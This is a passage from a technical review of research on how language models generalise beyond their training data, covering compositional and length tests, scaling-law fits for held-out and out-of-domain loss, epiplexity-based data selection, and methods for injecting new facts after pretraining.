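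Models could also fail to follow a new order of operations and still answer correctly. Models trained on swap-then-shift and tested on shift-then-swap got all the answers right, but all their written steps were wrong. The order of these two operations doesn't affect the result, so the models could follow the order they knew. The researchers then added an operation that reverses the string, for which the order does matter. Models trained on shift-then-reverse and tested on reverse-then-shift got none of the answers right.

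These drops are large, but the training data did little to favor a general rule. In the test of new combinations, the models had trained on only three of the four possible pairs of operations, and a separate routine for each pair fits that data just as well as the rule "apply each operation in turn". Similarly, when all the training strings have the same length, a routine that works only for that length fits as well as a general one. The format test also changed more than the format, because the noise inserted, deleted or replaced symbols, which often altered the length of the string or the number of operations.

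Zhao and colleagues back their account with a general bound on the test error. Like the earlier bounds, it sets no useful limit when the whole test lies outside the support of the training data, so it is consistent with the models failing on new combinations but doesn't imply that they will.

### Whether a quick repair counts as reasoning

A very small amount of extra data fixed the failure on new combinations. The models quickly learned the missing combination when it made up about 1.5 in every 10,000 fine-tuning examples. For new arrangements of letters, adding examples worked well only if they were close to the test strings.

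Zhao and colleagues object that this is adaptation to new data, not reasoning. In their view, fine-tuning slightly expands what counts as in-distribution, and the next new combination will cause the same failure. They are right that once a model has been fine-tuned on a combination, testing it on that combination no longer measures performance outside the training data. But the models needed only a few new examples, covering a tiny share of the possible strings, which suggests that they could reuse what they had learned about each operation. A fairer test of reasoning would be to fine-tune the models on many combinations and see whether they eventually handle the remaining ones without further training.

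In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the blogger Goedecke raises a different objection, arguing that the task is computation rather than reasoning because the model applies fixed operations in order and never has to choose between approaches or detect its own mistakes. Reasoning models do both in ordinary language. Goedecke also argues that a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small to support conclusions about large ones, and that the paper never compares models with people, who also reason badly outside their field.

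The current version of the paper partly answers the point about size, since the 3-billion-parameter models and the fine-tuned ones failed in similar ways. However, the fine-tuned models were trained on about 3 million examples of this narrow task, which may have made them less flexible. The objection about computation limits the paper's broader claims, but the failure still matters because applying a known operation twice is a very basic part of reasoning.

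### How much variety a model needs

In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) directly varied the number of combinations in the training data. They made up 100 facts, each a pair of symbols standing in for a pair like France and Paris, and ten templates. Each template produced filler text and set where the two halves of a fact went. A fact appeared in one to nine of the ten templates, but they kept the overall frequency of each fact and template about the same. They then tested whether small transformers could complete each fact in templates where it had never appeared.

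The models always learned to complete the facts in familiar templates, but they often failed in new ones if each fact had appeared in only one or two templates and the position of the facts varied between templates. Even then, their accuracy on familiar templates was nearly perfect. When every template put the facts in the same place, having few templates per fact only slowed learning slightly.

With one template per fact, each template appears with only about ten of the 100 facts, so it gives a clue to the answer. A model that relies on this clue will fail when the fact appears outside that template. Whatever the exact cause, the experiment adds to the earlier findings on document counts because the number of mentions hardly changed. A fact repeated a thousand times in the same sentence may be harder to use in a new context than one that appears in many different sentences.

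After about 3,000 training steps, models did best with a moderate number of templates per fact, because using many templates slowed learning. By 16,000 steps, the models trained with many templates had caught up, while most of those trained with few had stopped improving.

The low-variety models could represent the right solution, and their training data were compatible with it, but ordinary training didn't find it. When Behnia and colleagues fixed a new model's input and output representations of each symbol to those of a high-variety model, the new model could learn from low-variety data and still recall facts in new templates. Fixing only the input or only the output representations did not restore recall.

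### Combining functions that the model learned separately

Researchers had earlier studied a similar question about in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. In 2022, Garg and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of inputs and outputs from many functions. After training on linear functions, a transformer could predict the outputs of a new linear function from a few examples about as well as standard statistical methods.

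*Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni, 2023) extended this to mixtures of function types. In one test, the functions had 20 inputs, and either all of them affected the output or only two did. A model trained on an even mix of both types could identify the type from 16 examples, and was almost as accurate on each type as a model trained only on that type. The models trained on only one type did poorly on the other, although both types were linear.

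The researchers then trained a model on straight lines and sine waves. It predicted either one well, but its predictions became erratic when the examples came from a weighted sum of the two. The predictions were still reasonable when one of them dominated the sum, because the sum was then close to a function the model had trained on.

The failure makes sense because each training sequence came from either a line or a wave, so the ideal predictor for that mixture would give sums no probability. Training never rewarded the model for learning that functions can be added together. Yadlowsky and colleagues suggest that in-context learning may depend more on what pretraining covers than on any general ability of transformers to learn new functions. Their evidence is small in scale, since it comes from a 9.5-million-parameter model and a few types of function.

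They also tested waves with unusual frequencies. The training frequencies followed a gamma distribution with shape 6 and scale 1/6, so they averaged 1 and only about one wave in 44 million had a frequency above 5. Accuracy was good near the average and got much worse towards the extremes. This is formally density shift, since every positive frequency has some probability. But the model would have seen few or no waves from the extremes, so in practice very rare frequencies were little different from missing ones.

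Models have shown similar weaknesses on language tasks. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, cite the benchmarks SCAN (2018), COGS (2020) and CFQ (2020), which test new combinations of familiar words and structures. Models lost substantial accuracy on all three when the combinations were outside their training data.

### Longer inputs under the same rule

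Barman and colleagues use a philosophical puzzle from Saul Kripke to study greater length. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Their past answers, however many there are, fit addition, but they also fit "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. This is the same problem as the two rules for the square, which agreed on every training point. The puzzle applies to people as much as to models, and a preference for simple rules would favour addition, so it doesn't by itself predict when a model will fail.

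Researchers fine-tuned several language models on 50,000 addition problems each, with numbers up to a maximum length, then tested them on slightly longer numbers.

| Model | Maximum digits in fine-tuning | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
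| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with column labels | 20 | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

The last row used a method called Abacus, which labels each digit with its column, such as units or tens. The labels contain no information about how to add or when to carry, yet accuracy on numbers three or four digits longer rose from zero to 34.2%. Much of the failure therefore seems to come from difficulty lining up the digits. Absolute positions may have caused a similar problem for the chain-of-thought models in Yang and colleagues' tests. This fits a 2023 theory described by Voigt and colleagues, which predicts that transformers handle longer inputs only if the rule that works at every length is simpler for the network than a rule tied to particular positions.

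Better number representations helped less. In Llama-3.2-1B, a simple probe could read the last digit of the sum from the model's internal activity 12.7% of the time. Extra training on the structure of numbers raised this to 84.8%, but accuracy on numbers three or four digits longer was still only 0.1%.

Barman and colleagues also gave larger models the rule for addition in the prompt and asked them to record every step. As the numbers grew from 5 to 35 digits, accuracy fell from 90% to 39% for Qwen3-32B and from 82% to 0% for Llama-3.1-70B. These models had not gone through the narrow fine-tuning, and the prompt contained the rule, so a missing rule can't explain the decline.

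An accumulation of small errors may explain much of Qwen3-32B's drop in accuracy on longer sums. If every digit had the same independent chance of error, a model with 90% accuracy at 5 digits would have 0.9⁷, or 48%, at 35 digits, which is not far above Qwen3-32B's actual 39%. The same calculation gives 25% for Llama, so its fall to zero suggests a sharper failure on long inputs. It is also unclear how closely the models followed the rule, since only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit sums included a correct record of every step.

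One test used word problems to measure separately whether models could find a rule and whether they could apply it. In one problem, someone collects 16 eggs, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each, which gives the formula (a − b − c) × d. The models had to write this formula and then use it on a matching problem about a ceramics laboratory. Qwen3-32B found the right formula for 191 of 214 problems. It then solved 181 of those with ordinary numbers, but only 90 when the researchers extended the scale of the numbers. For problems like these, a calculator would probably help the model more than additional examples of the formula.

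### Comparing the four kinds of novelty

The size of the drop varies most for **new combinations of known parts**. Voigt and colleagues' models lost about 30% of their accuracy on new structures after training on a million programs, whereas the DataAlchemy models lost nearly everything after training on three pairs of operations. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but Behnia and colleagues found the same pattern within a single task by changing only the variety of the training data. Broad pretraining is therefore most likely to help with this kind of novelty, since a large corpus uses the same facts and methods in many contexts.

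**Greater length** caused some of the steepest drops in performance, and training on more examples of the same lengths would probably not prevent them. Changing how the model represents position helped, as did training on more than one length. When Zhao and colleagues packed their training strings together so that the effective length varied, models handled new lengths better, but filling the empty space with padding made no difference. Even a model that has the right rule can fail on long inputs, because they give it more chances to make a mistake.

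The evidence on **new formats** is weaker. The fine-tuned models were very sensitive to noise, but their training questions had all followed one rigid format, and much of the noise also changed the problem itself. Noise in the letters or the operations did far more harm than noise elsewhere in the prompt. A model trained on ordinary text, with its typos and varied layouts, should be less sensitive, though Haller and colleagues' results with typos and Yoda's word order suggest that it will still be affected.

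A **new part** is different because failure can be unavoidable. If the symbol for "shift" never appears in the training data, neither a model nor a person could work out its meaning from that data. The 0% scores on unfamiliar operations are therefore not evidence of poor reasoning. To answer such a question, the model needs an explanation or examples of the new part in its training data or in the prompt.

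## How scaling changes error inside and outside the training data

Many of the failures on new combinations and longer inputs came from small models or narrow training data, so larger models and more text might fix them. Researchers usually study the effect of scale by measuring loss, which changes more smoothly than accuracy. Loss on text like the training corpus falls very regularly as models and datasets grow. Loss on other text usually falls too, but how far it can fall depends heavily on what the corpus contains.

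### Fitting a power law to loss

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. To fit one, researchers train many models, measure their loss on held-out text (text from the same corpus that the models did not train on), and find the constants that best match the results. A common form is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a limited model and limited data.

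*Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues, 2024) trained 88 models on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. The fit gave E = 2.00, A = 2,520, B = 7,160 and a = b = 0.45. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 10 billion training tokens, the predicted loss is about 2.00 + 0.22 + 0.23 = 2.45. Ten times as much data shrinks the last term to 0.08, so the loss falls to about 2.30. Another tenfold increase lowers it only to about 2.25.

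Each of the two shrinking terms is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, and its exponent gives the slope. E is harder to estimate because no real model reaches it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suspect that a poor estimate of E is often the reason their predictions fail. They prefer a slightly different formula, which puts E at 1.97 for the same corpus.

### Why held-out loss falls smoothly

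*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) explains the smooth fall in error by how far back in a text a model can usefully look. Tokens that are far apart are only weakly correlated. In a small corpus, coincidences hide these weak correlations, so a model can't learn them.

In their derivation, the relation between two tokens n places apart weakens as n^(−β), while the sampling noise in a corpus of P tokens shrinks as P^(−1/2). The model can use a relation once it is stronger than the noise, so the longest usable context grows as P^(1/(2β)). A longer context also makes the next token easier to predict. The uncertainty that more context could still remove falls as n^(−γ). Combining the two gives

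L − E ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

The researchers measured both exponents and compared the prediction with the loss of models they trained from scratch. For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, β is 0.88 and γ is 0.325, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. The measured loss curves agreed with both predictions over most of the range tested. On TinyStories, ten times as much text lets a model use about 3.7 times as much context and removes about 35% of the reducible loss. Halving the reducible loss takes about 42 times as much text.

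For any one distance between tokens, the improvement starts only once the corpus passes a certain size. But that size differs for each distance, and the overall loss averages over all distances, so it falls smoothly.

The theory assumes that models quickly learn to use as much context as their training data supports, which the researchers confirmed for contexts of up to 12 tokens. They had to estimate γ from trained models because counting every possible context is infeasible. Even their largest datasets supported a usable context of only a few tens of tokens, so it is unclear whether the same explanation holds for models trained on trillions of tokens. Both exponents are also specific to a particular corpus, so the theory explains why loss falls on more text from that corpus but gives no reason to expect the same fall on a different kind of text.

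### Predicting loss on other text

Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that a model's loss on one kind of text predicts its loss on another fairly well:

Ly ≈ K(Lx − Ex)^k + Ey

Here Lx is the model's loss on held-out text from its training corpus, and Ly is its loss on the other data. Ex and Ey are estimates of what Lx and Ly would be with unlimited parameters and unlimited text from the same training corpus. K sets how much a change in one loss affects the other, and k sets the shape of the curve. For benchmark questions, Ly is the loss on the correct answer, given the question.

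For models trained on FineWeb-Edu and tested on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, the fit gave K = 0.93, k = 1.08, Ex = 1.97 and Ey = 2.12. A model with a training loss of 2.47 therefore has a predicted HellaSwag loss of 0.93 × (2.47 − 1.97)^1.08 + 2.12 = 2.56. The table compares HellaSwag with ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions for which K = 4.68, k = 0.36 and Ey = 0.07.

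| Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Predicted loss on HellaSwag | Predicted loss on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|
| 2.97 | 3.05 | 4.75 |
| 2.47 | 2.56 | 3.72 |
| 2.22 | 2.33 | 2.91 |

HellaSwag loss falls almost one for one with training loss. ARC-Easy loss falls faster as the model improves, because k is below 1. The researchers suggest that ARC-Easy questions may belong to a rare part of the training distribution, which models fit only when they are large or late in training. But when the researchers trained models on text with little or no code and tested them on code, k was above 1, so further improvement on English helped less and less.

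The floor Ey also depends on the training corpus. For HellaSwag, it was 2.08 for models trained on general web pages and 2.48 for models trained only on code. If these estimates are right, no amount of extra code would close the 0.4 gap. With a gap of that size, a code-trained model gives each correct token about two thirds as much probability, on average, as a web-trained model does.

The researchers could use the fits to predict the loss of models trained with 20 times as much computing power as any model used in the fitting. They also predicted how a 3.3-billion-parameter model would do on specific tests after training on a new corpus. The accuracy of these predictions varied widely by test, and their best method was off by 1.2% on HellaSwag but 10.2% on ARC-Easy.

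### Which training choices move the curve

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested what determines this relationship. They used over 6,000 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). Most came from models they trained themselves, with up to 420 million parameters, and the rest came from published models with up to 20 billion. They compared models that differed in only one factor: training corpus, tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), architecture, size, context length or optimiser settings.

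A change that only makes a model better or worse overall moves its checkpoints along the same curve of test loss against training loss, while one that affects how well learning carries over to the tests puts them on a new curve. The researchers measured the area between the fitted curves, using loss in bits per byte so that models with different tokenizers could be compared. Changing the corpus gave an area of 0.22, compared with 0.01 for the tokenizer and 0.02 for each of the other factors. Over the range they used, the average gap was 0.11 bits per byte for the corpus and at most 0.01 for any other factor.

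Even very different architectures made little difference. Llama is a transformer, while Mamba processes text through a running internal state instead of attention. After about 8 billion tokens, models of each type with around 420 million parameters had these losses:

| Training corpus | Architecture | Average loss on five general text collections | Average loss on five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
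| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 did equally well on general text, but their benchmark losses differed by 0.74. The models trained on the Pile had the lowest loss on general text but did worse on the benchmarks than those trained on FineWeb-Edu. So models trained on different corpora may differ in how well they answer questions even when their losses on general text are equal.

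However, over 80% of the gap between the two Llama models comes from one benchmark, MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. The FineWeb-Edu model's loss on MMLU was 2.24, and the C4 model's was 5.33. The C4 model was slightly better on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. FineWeb-Edu seems to be a better corpus for exam questions in particular, as expected from a collection of educational pages.

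Larger models reach lower loss on both training text and tests, but their losses fall on the same curve as those of smaller models. A lower test loss doesn't guarantee more correct answers. Mamba's loss on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, followed the curve even though its accuracy never rose above chance.

The tests were all common benchmarks, so the results don't show that architecture is unimportant for questions far from the training data. Yang and colleagues' recursive and chain-of-thought models performed equally well on familiar expressions but very differently once a planted shortcut stopped working. Labelling digit columns also greatly improved addition of longer numbers. Architecture may matter little for the mild shifts between web text and benchmarks but a great deal when inputs go beyond the training range.

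### When a corpus leaves out a kind of text

A model can have a low average loss and still predict some kinds of text extremely badly. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit*, looked for such failures with Paloma, a collection of text from 546 domains, such as individual Reddit forums and programming languages. They trained six models with 1 billion parameters on about 150 billion tokens each. Three learned only from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and three from corpora that also included sources such as books, code and academic papers.

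The researchers compared the models by perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. On Max, a programming language for music, two of the web-only models had perplexities of 1,409 and 21,652. The third had a perplexity of 391,171 on papers from the preprint site arXiv. Guessing uniformly at random from the models' vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would have given a perplexity of about 50,000, so the third model did worse than chance on the arXiv text by confidently predicting the wrong tokens.

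The same model had a perplexity of only 14 on another collection of academic papers, so the cause was not a lack of academic subjects in its training data. The arXiv files contained a lot of LaTeX, the code that scientists use to format papers and equations, and the researchers suggest that the filters used to clean web corpora may remove such text completely. Training data can therefore cover a subject in ordinary prose but lack it in another format.

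More training did not reliably fix these gaps. For some domains, the web-only models' perplexity rose as they were trained on more tokens, while models trained on mixed sources mostly improved steadily. The comparison on programming languages may favour the mixed corpora, because the researchers did not remove overlapping code from the training data. These results are mainly of historical interest, since developers now routinely train models on code. But the same problem could still affect any text that a developer's filters remove.

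Overall loss is a poor way to find such gaps because common tokens contribute so much to it. In one 7-billion-parameter model, 5% of the vocabulary accounted for about half of the total loss. A model can therefore lower its average loss a great deal without getting better at rare material.

### Larger models on specialised questions

*Exploring Language Model Generalization in Low-Resource Extractive QA* (Sengupta, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reported that larger models do not always do better in specialised fields. The researchers took models trained on general questions about Wikipedia and tested them on other subjects without further training. The task was extractive question answering, in which the model has to copy the answer from a passage it receives. The models included BiDAF, a small model from before transformers became standard, and RoBERTa, a larger transformer. The researchers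 scored answers by F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one and penalises extra words.

| Questions | Average length of correct answer (characters) | BiDAF: F1 | BiDAF: answer length | RoBERTa: F1 | RoBERTa: answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 19 | 76.0 | 25 | 90.0 | 18 |
| COVID-19 research | 93 | 38.3 | 987 | 40.2 | 26 |
| Legal contracts | 120 | 16.8 | 5,261 | 7.7 | 20 |
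| Technical support | 157 | 14.6 | 4,303 | 5.9 | 27 |

BiDAF beat RoBERTa on legal and technical questions, but its answers were dozens of times too long, so it may have scored higher only because it included more of the right words. RoBERTa seems to have learned from its training questions that answers are short. This is good evidence that a stronger model can learn a pattern that fails on other data. It is weak evidence that size itself is harmful, partly because the two models differ in much more than size.

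Later studies have mostly found that larger models do better on new tasks. In Mayilvahanan and colleagues' experiments, models with lower training loss also had lower test loss at every size. Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, trained models with 124 million and 1.3 billion parameters on the same mix of text. The larger model scored higher on nine of ten benchmarks but lower on BBQ, a test of social bias, where its accuracy was 32.3%, compared with 40.6% for the smaller model. None of these studies repeated the specialised extraction task, but their results suggest that failures like RoBERTa's are exceptions.

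### Validation sets matched to capabilities

Developers often change the mix of data partway through training. Loss on held-out text from the original mix then no longer reliably predicts benchmark scores. *SuperValid* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tries to solve this with separate validation sets for six abilities: knowledge, two levels of mathematics, two kinds of coding, and reasoning.

They start with questions from 16 benchmarks and use a language model to extract the concepts and reasoning patterns involved. They then search a web corpus for related passages and have a second model discard irrelevant ones. Finally, a model rewrites what remains into new explanations, questions and worked solutions. The result is about 86,000 texts. The researchers convert a model's loss L on the texts for one ability into a predicted benchmark score with an S-shaped curve:

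score = c + (1 − c)/(1 + exp(α(L − β)))

where c is the score from guessing, and α and β set the steepness and midpoint of the curve. Unlike a power law, this curve can't predict a score below chance or above 100%.

Across all settings, the average squared error was 0.00151, or a typical error of about 4 percentage points. For the knowledge benchmarks, the typical error was about 2.6 points with the full method, 4.8 with the retrieved passages alone and 8.5 with the original questions and answers, so the rewriting seems to matter. In another test, the researchers trained a model on 1 trillion tokens, then on another trillion from a mix with more synthetic data. The relationship between ordinary validation loss and benchmark scores changed abruptly at the switch, but the relationship between SuperValid loss and those scores stayed about the same.

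The method looks useful for tracking training, but it doesn't measure ability on unfamiliar questions. Its validation texts come from the benchmarks it predicts and from web pages that many models have probably trained on. The reported errors mostly describe how well a curve fits a given group of models, so errors on new models could be larger. Loss per token also isn't fully comparable between models with different tokenizers.

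### Choosing data by how much a model can learn from it

Developers can also try to improve performance on unfamiliar tasks by choosing better training data. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a way to measure how much reusable structure a dataset contains. They imagine describing the data in two parts: a program that captures its patterns, and the details that the program can't predict. Epiplexity is the length of the program in the shortest such description, when the program has only a limited amount of computing power. In symbols, it is |P*|, where P* is the program that minimises

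|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the program's length, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to describe the data X using the program's predictions.

A simple estimate of epiplexity is the area between a model's loss curve during training and its final loss. Suppose training lasts 1,000 batches. On one endlessly repeated sentence, the loss might fall from 10 to 0 within ten batches, giving an area of about 50. On random characters, the loss would never fall, so the area would be zero. On varied text, it might fall steadily from 10 to 3 over the whole run, giving an area of about 3,500. The idea is that a model that keeps learning from its data builds up internal methods it can reuse elsewhere. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity doesn't guarantee this, because the structure a model learns may be irrelevant to a particular task.

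Su and colleagues found some support for the idea by training separate models on five parts of the Pile. Epiplexity correlated strongly with average benchmark accuracy (0.88), though five points are very few. They then built EpiSelect, which decides during training how much text to take from each domain. It repeatedly fits this power law to the loss on each domain m:

L_m = ε_m + β_m (Σ γ_mk n_k)^(−α_m)

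The sum runs over all domains k. The model has seen n_k tokens from domain k so far, and γ_mk is the weight of those tokens in learning domain m. ε_m is again the loss that training can't remove. EpiSelect uses these curves to estimate how much one more token from each domain would increase total epiplexity, and samples domains with larger gains more often.

If domains did not affect one another, the estimated gain from a domain would be α(L − ε), where α is the domain's exponent and L − ε is the loss that training could still remove. With an exponent of 0.3, the estimated gain would be 0.6 for a domain with 2.0 of removable loss and 0.06 for one with 0.2. EpiSelect samples each domain with probability proportional to the exponential of its estimated gain, so it would draw from the first domain about 1.7 times as often as from the second.

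The researchers trained models on 15 billion tokens from the Common Pile, a collection of public-domain and openly available text with 30 domains. They compared EpiSelect with sampling in the natural proportions and with ADO, an earlier selection method. Average accuracy on ten benchmarks was:

| Parameters | Natural proportions | ADO | EpiSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 38.7% | 39.4% | 39.5% |
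| 1.3 billion | 42.2% | 42.8% | 43.3% |

The larger model's 1.1-point gain is small but probably real, since results varied by only 0.1–0.2 points between runs. For the smaller model, EpiSelect and ADO were practically tied. Nobody has yet shown that the benefit continues to grow in commercial-size models.

Su and colleagues also trained a text generator to produce data with high epiplexity. Further training on this text raised GPT-2's average score on a set of language tasks, after fine-tuning, from 73.9 to 76.7. But text from an untrained copy of the generator raised it to 76.0, so most of the gain did not depend on epiplexity.

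### Where diversity helps and what it costs

Adding a kind of text helps most when the corpus has little or none of it. Suppose that each domain follows the FineWeb-Edu curve separately and that nothing carries over between domains. If a developer replaced 1 billion of 10 billion web tokens with tokens from another domain, the loss on web text would rise by about 0.01. If the other domain previously had 100 million tokens, the loss on that domain would fall by about 1.2. Accuracy on facts similarly improves less with each additional relevant document.

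Su and colleagues' fitted weights suggest that assuming no transfer between domains is roughly right. Tokens from a domain mostly reduced loss on that domain, and only a few pairs of domains affected each other strongly. Adding domains just for variety can therefore waste a limited training budget. When the researchers trained a small model only on web pages, the Pile's largest domain, it beat a model trained on a mix chosen by ADO. Their benchmarks mostly used ordinary English, so training on specialised domains probably did little to raise the score.

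Web pages cover a huge range of subjects, so this doesn't mean that a narrow corpus is better. A benchmark of ordinary English also wouldn't reveal a gap like the one for LaTeX. Whether a specialised domain is worth its share of the budget depends on which questions people will ask, and developers of general-purpose models can only partly know that in advance. Including a modest amount of many kinds of text is a sensible precaution, but giving each kind a large, equal share would leave too little room for the text that most questions depend on.

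## Facts added after pretraining and how far they carry

Some facts are too private or too recent to be in any pretraining corpus, but developers can teach them to a model afterwards. Models can usually learn to repeat these facts, but often can't use them to answer questions that look different from the training examples. Learning new facts can also make a model forget old ones.

### Ways to add facts

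Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's parameters. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is cheaper because it leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small correction to them. Most of a transformer's parameters belong to large grids of numbers called matrices. If a matrix W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts all 16.8 million of its numbers. LoRA replaces W with

W + BA

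Leaving out a fixed scaling factor, the correction is the product BA, where B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Training only has to find the 131,072 numbers in A and B, less than 1% of the roughly 16.8 million in a full 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. The number 16 is the rank of the correction, and a higher rank allows a more complex one.

Continued pretraining trains the model on the same next-token task as before but with new documents, usually mixed with general text to limit forgetting. A hypernetwork is a network that produces parameters for another network. In the version discussed below, it takes a few facts as input and outputs the A and B matrices, and training changes only the hypernetwork. All of these methods store facts in parameters, whereas retrieval looks them up for each question.

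### Repeating a fact and using it

Suppose a developer teaches a model the sentence "Max Shippee plays Gram on *The Young and the Restless*", the fact that seemed to be missing from nanochat's corpus. The easiest test is to give the model the start of the sentence and see whether it fills in the rest. Harder tests include a rephrased question (which character does Shippee portray?), a reversed question (who plays Gram?), and a multi-step question (where was the actor who plays Gram born?).

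Models trained on a sentence such as "Max Shippee plays Gram" often fail to answer who plays Gram, a problem researchers call the reversal curse. The training makes "Gram" more likely after "Max Shippee plays", but does little to make "Max Shippee" more likely after a question about Gram.

Failures on rephrased questions are easier to fix. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), models first memorised 100 facts for each of several relations, then trained on only some of them with more natural prompts. They could then recall the other memorised facts from prompts they had never seen, and training with ten prompts worked better than with one. Some of this ability carried over from English to other languages.

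### Which facts and training formats transfer

In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) used LoRA to fine-tune Gemini 1.5 Pro on facts from 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024, after the model's training cutoff. The model then answered only 11% of questions about the articles correctly. When they fine-tuned the same model to write in ten different tones, such as sarcastic or formal, another model matched its responses to the right tone 96.3% of the time.

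To find out why, they ran nearly 4,000 experiments that varied the facts, the training format and the test. They kept only test questions that the model answered correctly in all five attempts when it had the information in its prompt, so any failures came from the fine-tuning. Question-answer pairs were generally the best training format, even beating Wikipedia-style articles when the test was to fill in a blank in such an article. Numbers were harder to learn than other facts. For example, one model gave the number of donors to a campaign as 912 instead of 578. Accuracy also fell as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, even though the training data grew in proportion.

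It made little difference whether the facts were about real people, fictional people or a character the model was playing. But models were poor at multi-step reasoning with the facts they had learned, even when they could state those facts if asked directly. Training on worked examples that used the facts helped with reasoning questions but made direct recall worse.

Jan, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, compared formats more directly. They wrote 126 facts about events in 2024, such as the Olympics and the US election, and turned each one into four training tasks. They then asked one rephrased direct question about each fact, and one broader question that required the model to apply it. These are the averages for five models:

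| Training task | Direct questions | Broader questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 53% | 24% |
| Filling in blanks | 34% | 15% |
| Converting text to structured data | 20% | 16% |
| Translating from French | 16% | 12% |

Most models had scored 5–10% on the direct questions before training, so translation taught them little. Jan and colleagues attribute this to how deeply each task makes a model process the content. A simpler explanation is that a model can translate a French sentence without storing the fact in it, but has to learn the fact to answer a question about it. Question-answer training is also the most similar to the test.

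Larger models retained more. After question-answer training, accuracy on direct questions rose from 38% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 72% for one with 72 billion. But even the largest model did much worse on the broader questions.

### How the benefit of size depends on the question

Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models*, used a much larger dataset to measure the effect of size. They built MegaWikiQA from Wikidata5M, a database of over 22 million facts, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object. A program starts from one fact and repeatedly moves to a fact whose subject is the previous fact's object. For example, it can go from Marie Curie to France, her country of citizenship, then to France's head of government, François Bayrou, and then to his birthplace, Bordères. Fixed templates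 turn each path into a question. The question for this path names only Curie and asks for the birthplace.

Paths have one to four steps, and the researchers used only relations that give a single answer. They sorted the questions into 39 subject domains and trained models on 1.25 million of them, leaving out philosophy, linguistics and civil engineering entirely. They tested the models on questions from these three domains in the original template wording, reworded by GPT-4.1, and in multiple-choice form. Another test used new questions from the training domains. Each test had 10,000 questions.

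The researchers applied full fine-tuning, LoRA and a hypernetwork to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They fitted the loss on each test to a power law, aT^b, where T is the number of parameters. Making the model ten times larger multiplies the loss by 10^b. For full fine-tuning on the training domains, b is −0.249, so the loss is multiplied by 0.56, a fall of 44%. The table gives each exponent and, in brackets, the fall in loss from a tenfold larger model.

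| Test | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Hypernetwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | −0.249 (44%) | −0.250 (44%) | −0.226 (41%) |
| Held-out domains, template wording | −0.183 (34%) | −0.151 (29%) | −0.184 (35%) |
| Held-out domains, rephrased | −0.069 (15%) | −0.083 (17%) | −0.107 (22%) |
| Held-out domains, multiple choice | −0.101 (21%) | −0.119 (24%) | −0.171 (33%) |

Increasing model size helped much less when the questions were reworded. Under full fine-tuning, halving the loss on the training domains would take a model about 16 times larger. Halving it on rephrased questions from the held-out domains would take a model about 23,000 times larger, or about 650 times larger with the hypernetwork instead of full fine-tuning. These last two figures are extrapolated far beyond the sizes tested, so they only illustrate how slowly the loss falls as models grow.

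Raising the rank of the LoRA correction didn't help much either. The loss on rephrased questions levelled off at about 0.80, and it was already close to that at the lowest rank.

### What the MegaWikiQA exponents leave open

None of the four tests measures recall of the injected facts, because even the questions from the training domains used only facts that were absent from the training set. Answering them depended mostly on knowledge from pretraining, and larger models have more of it. The 44% fall therefore doesn't show that larger models are better at storing injected facts. It probably reflects a mix of pretraining knowledge and practice with the question format.

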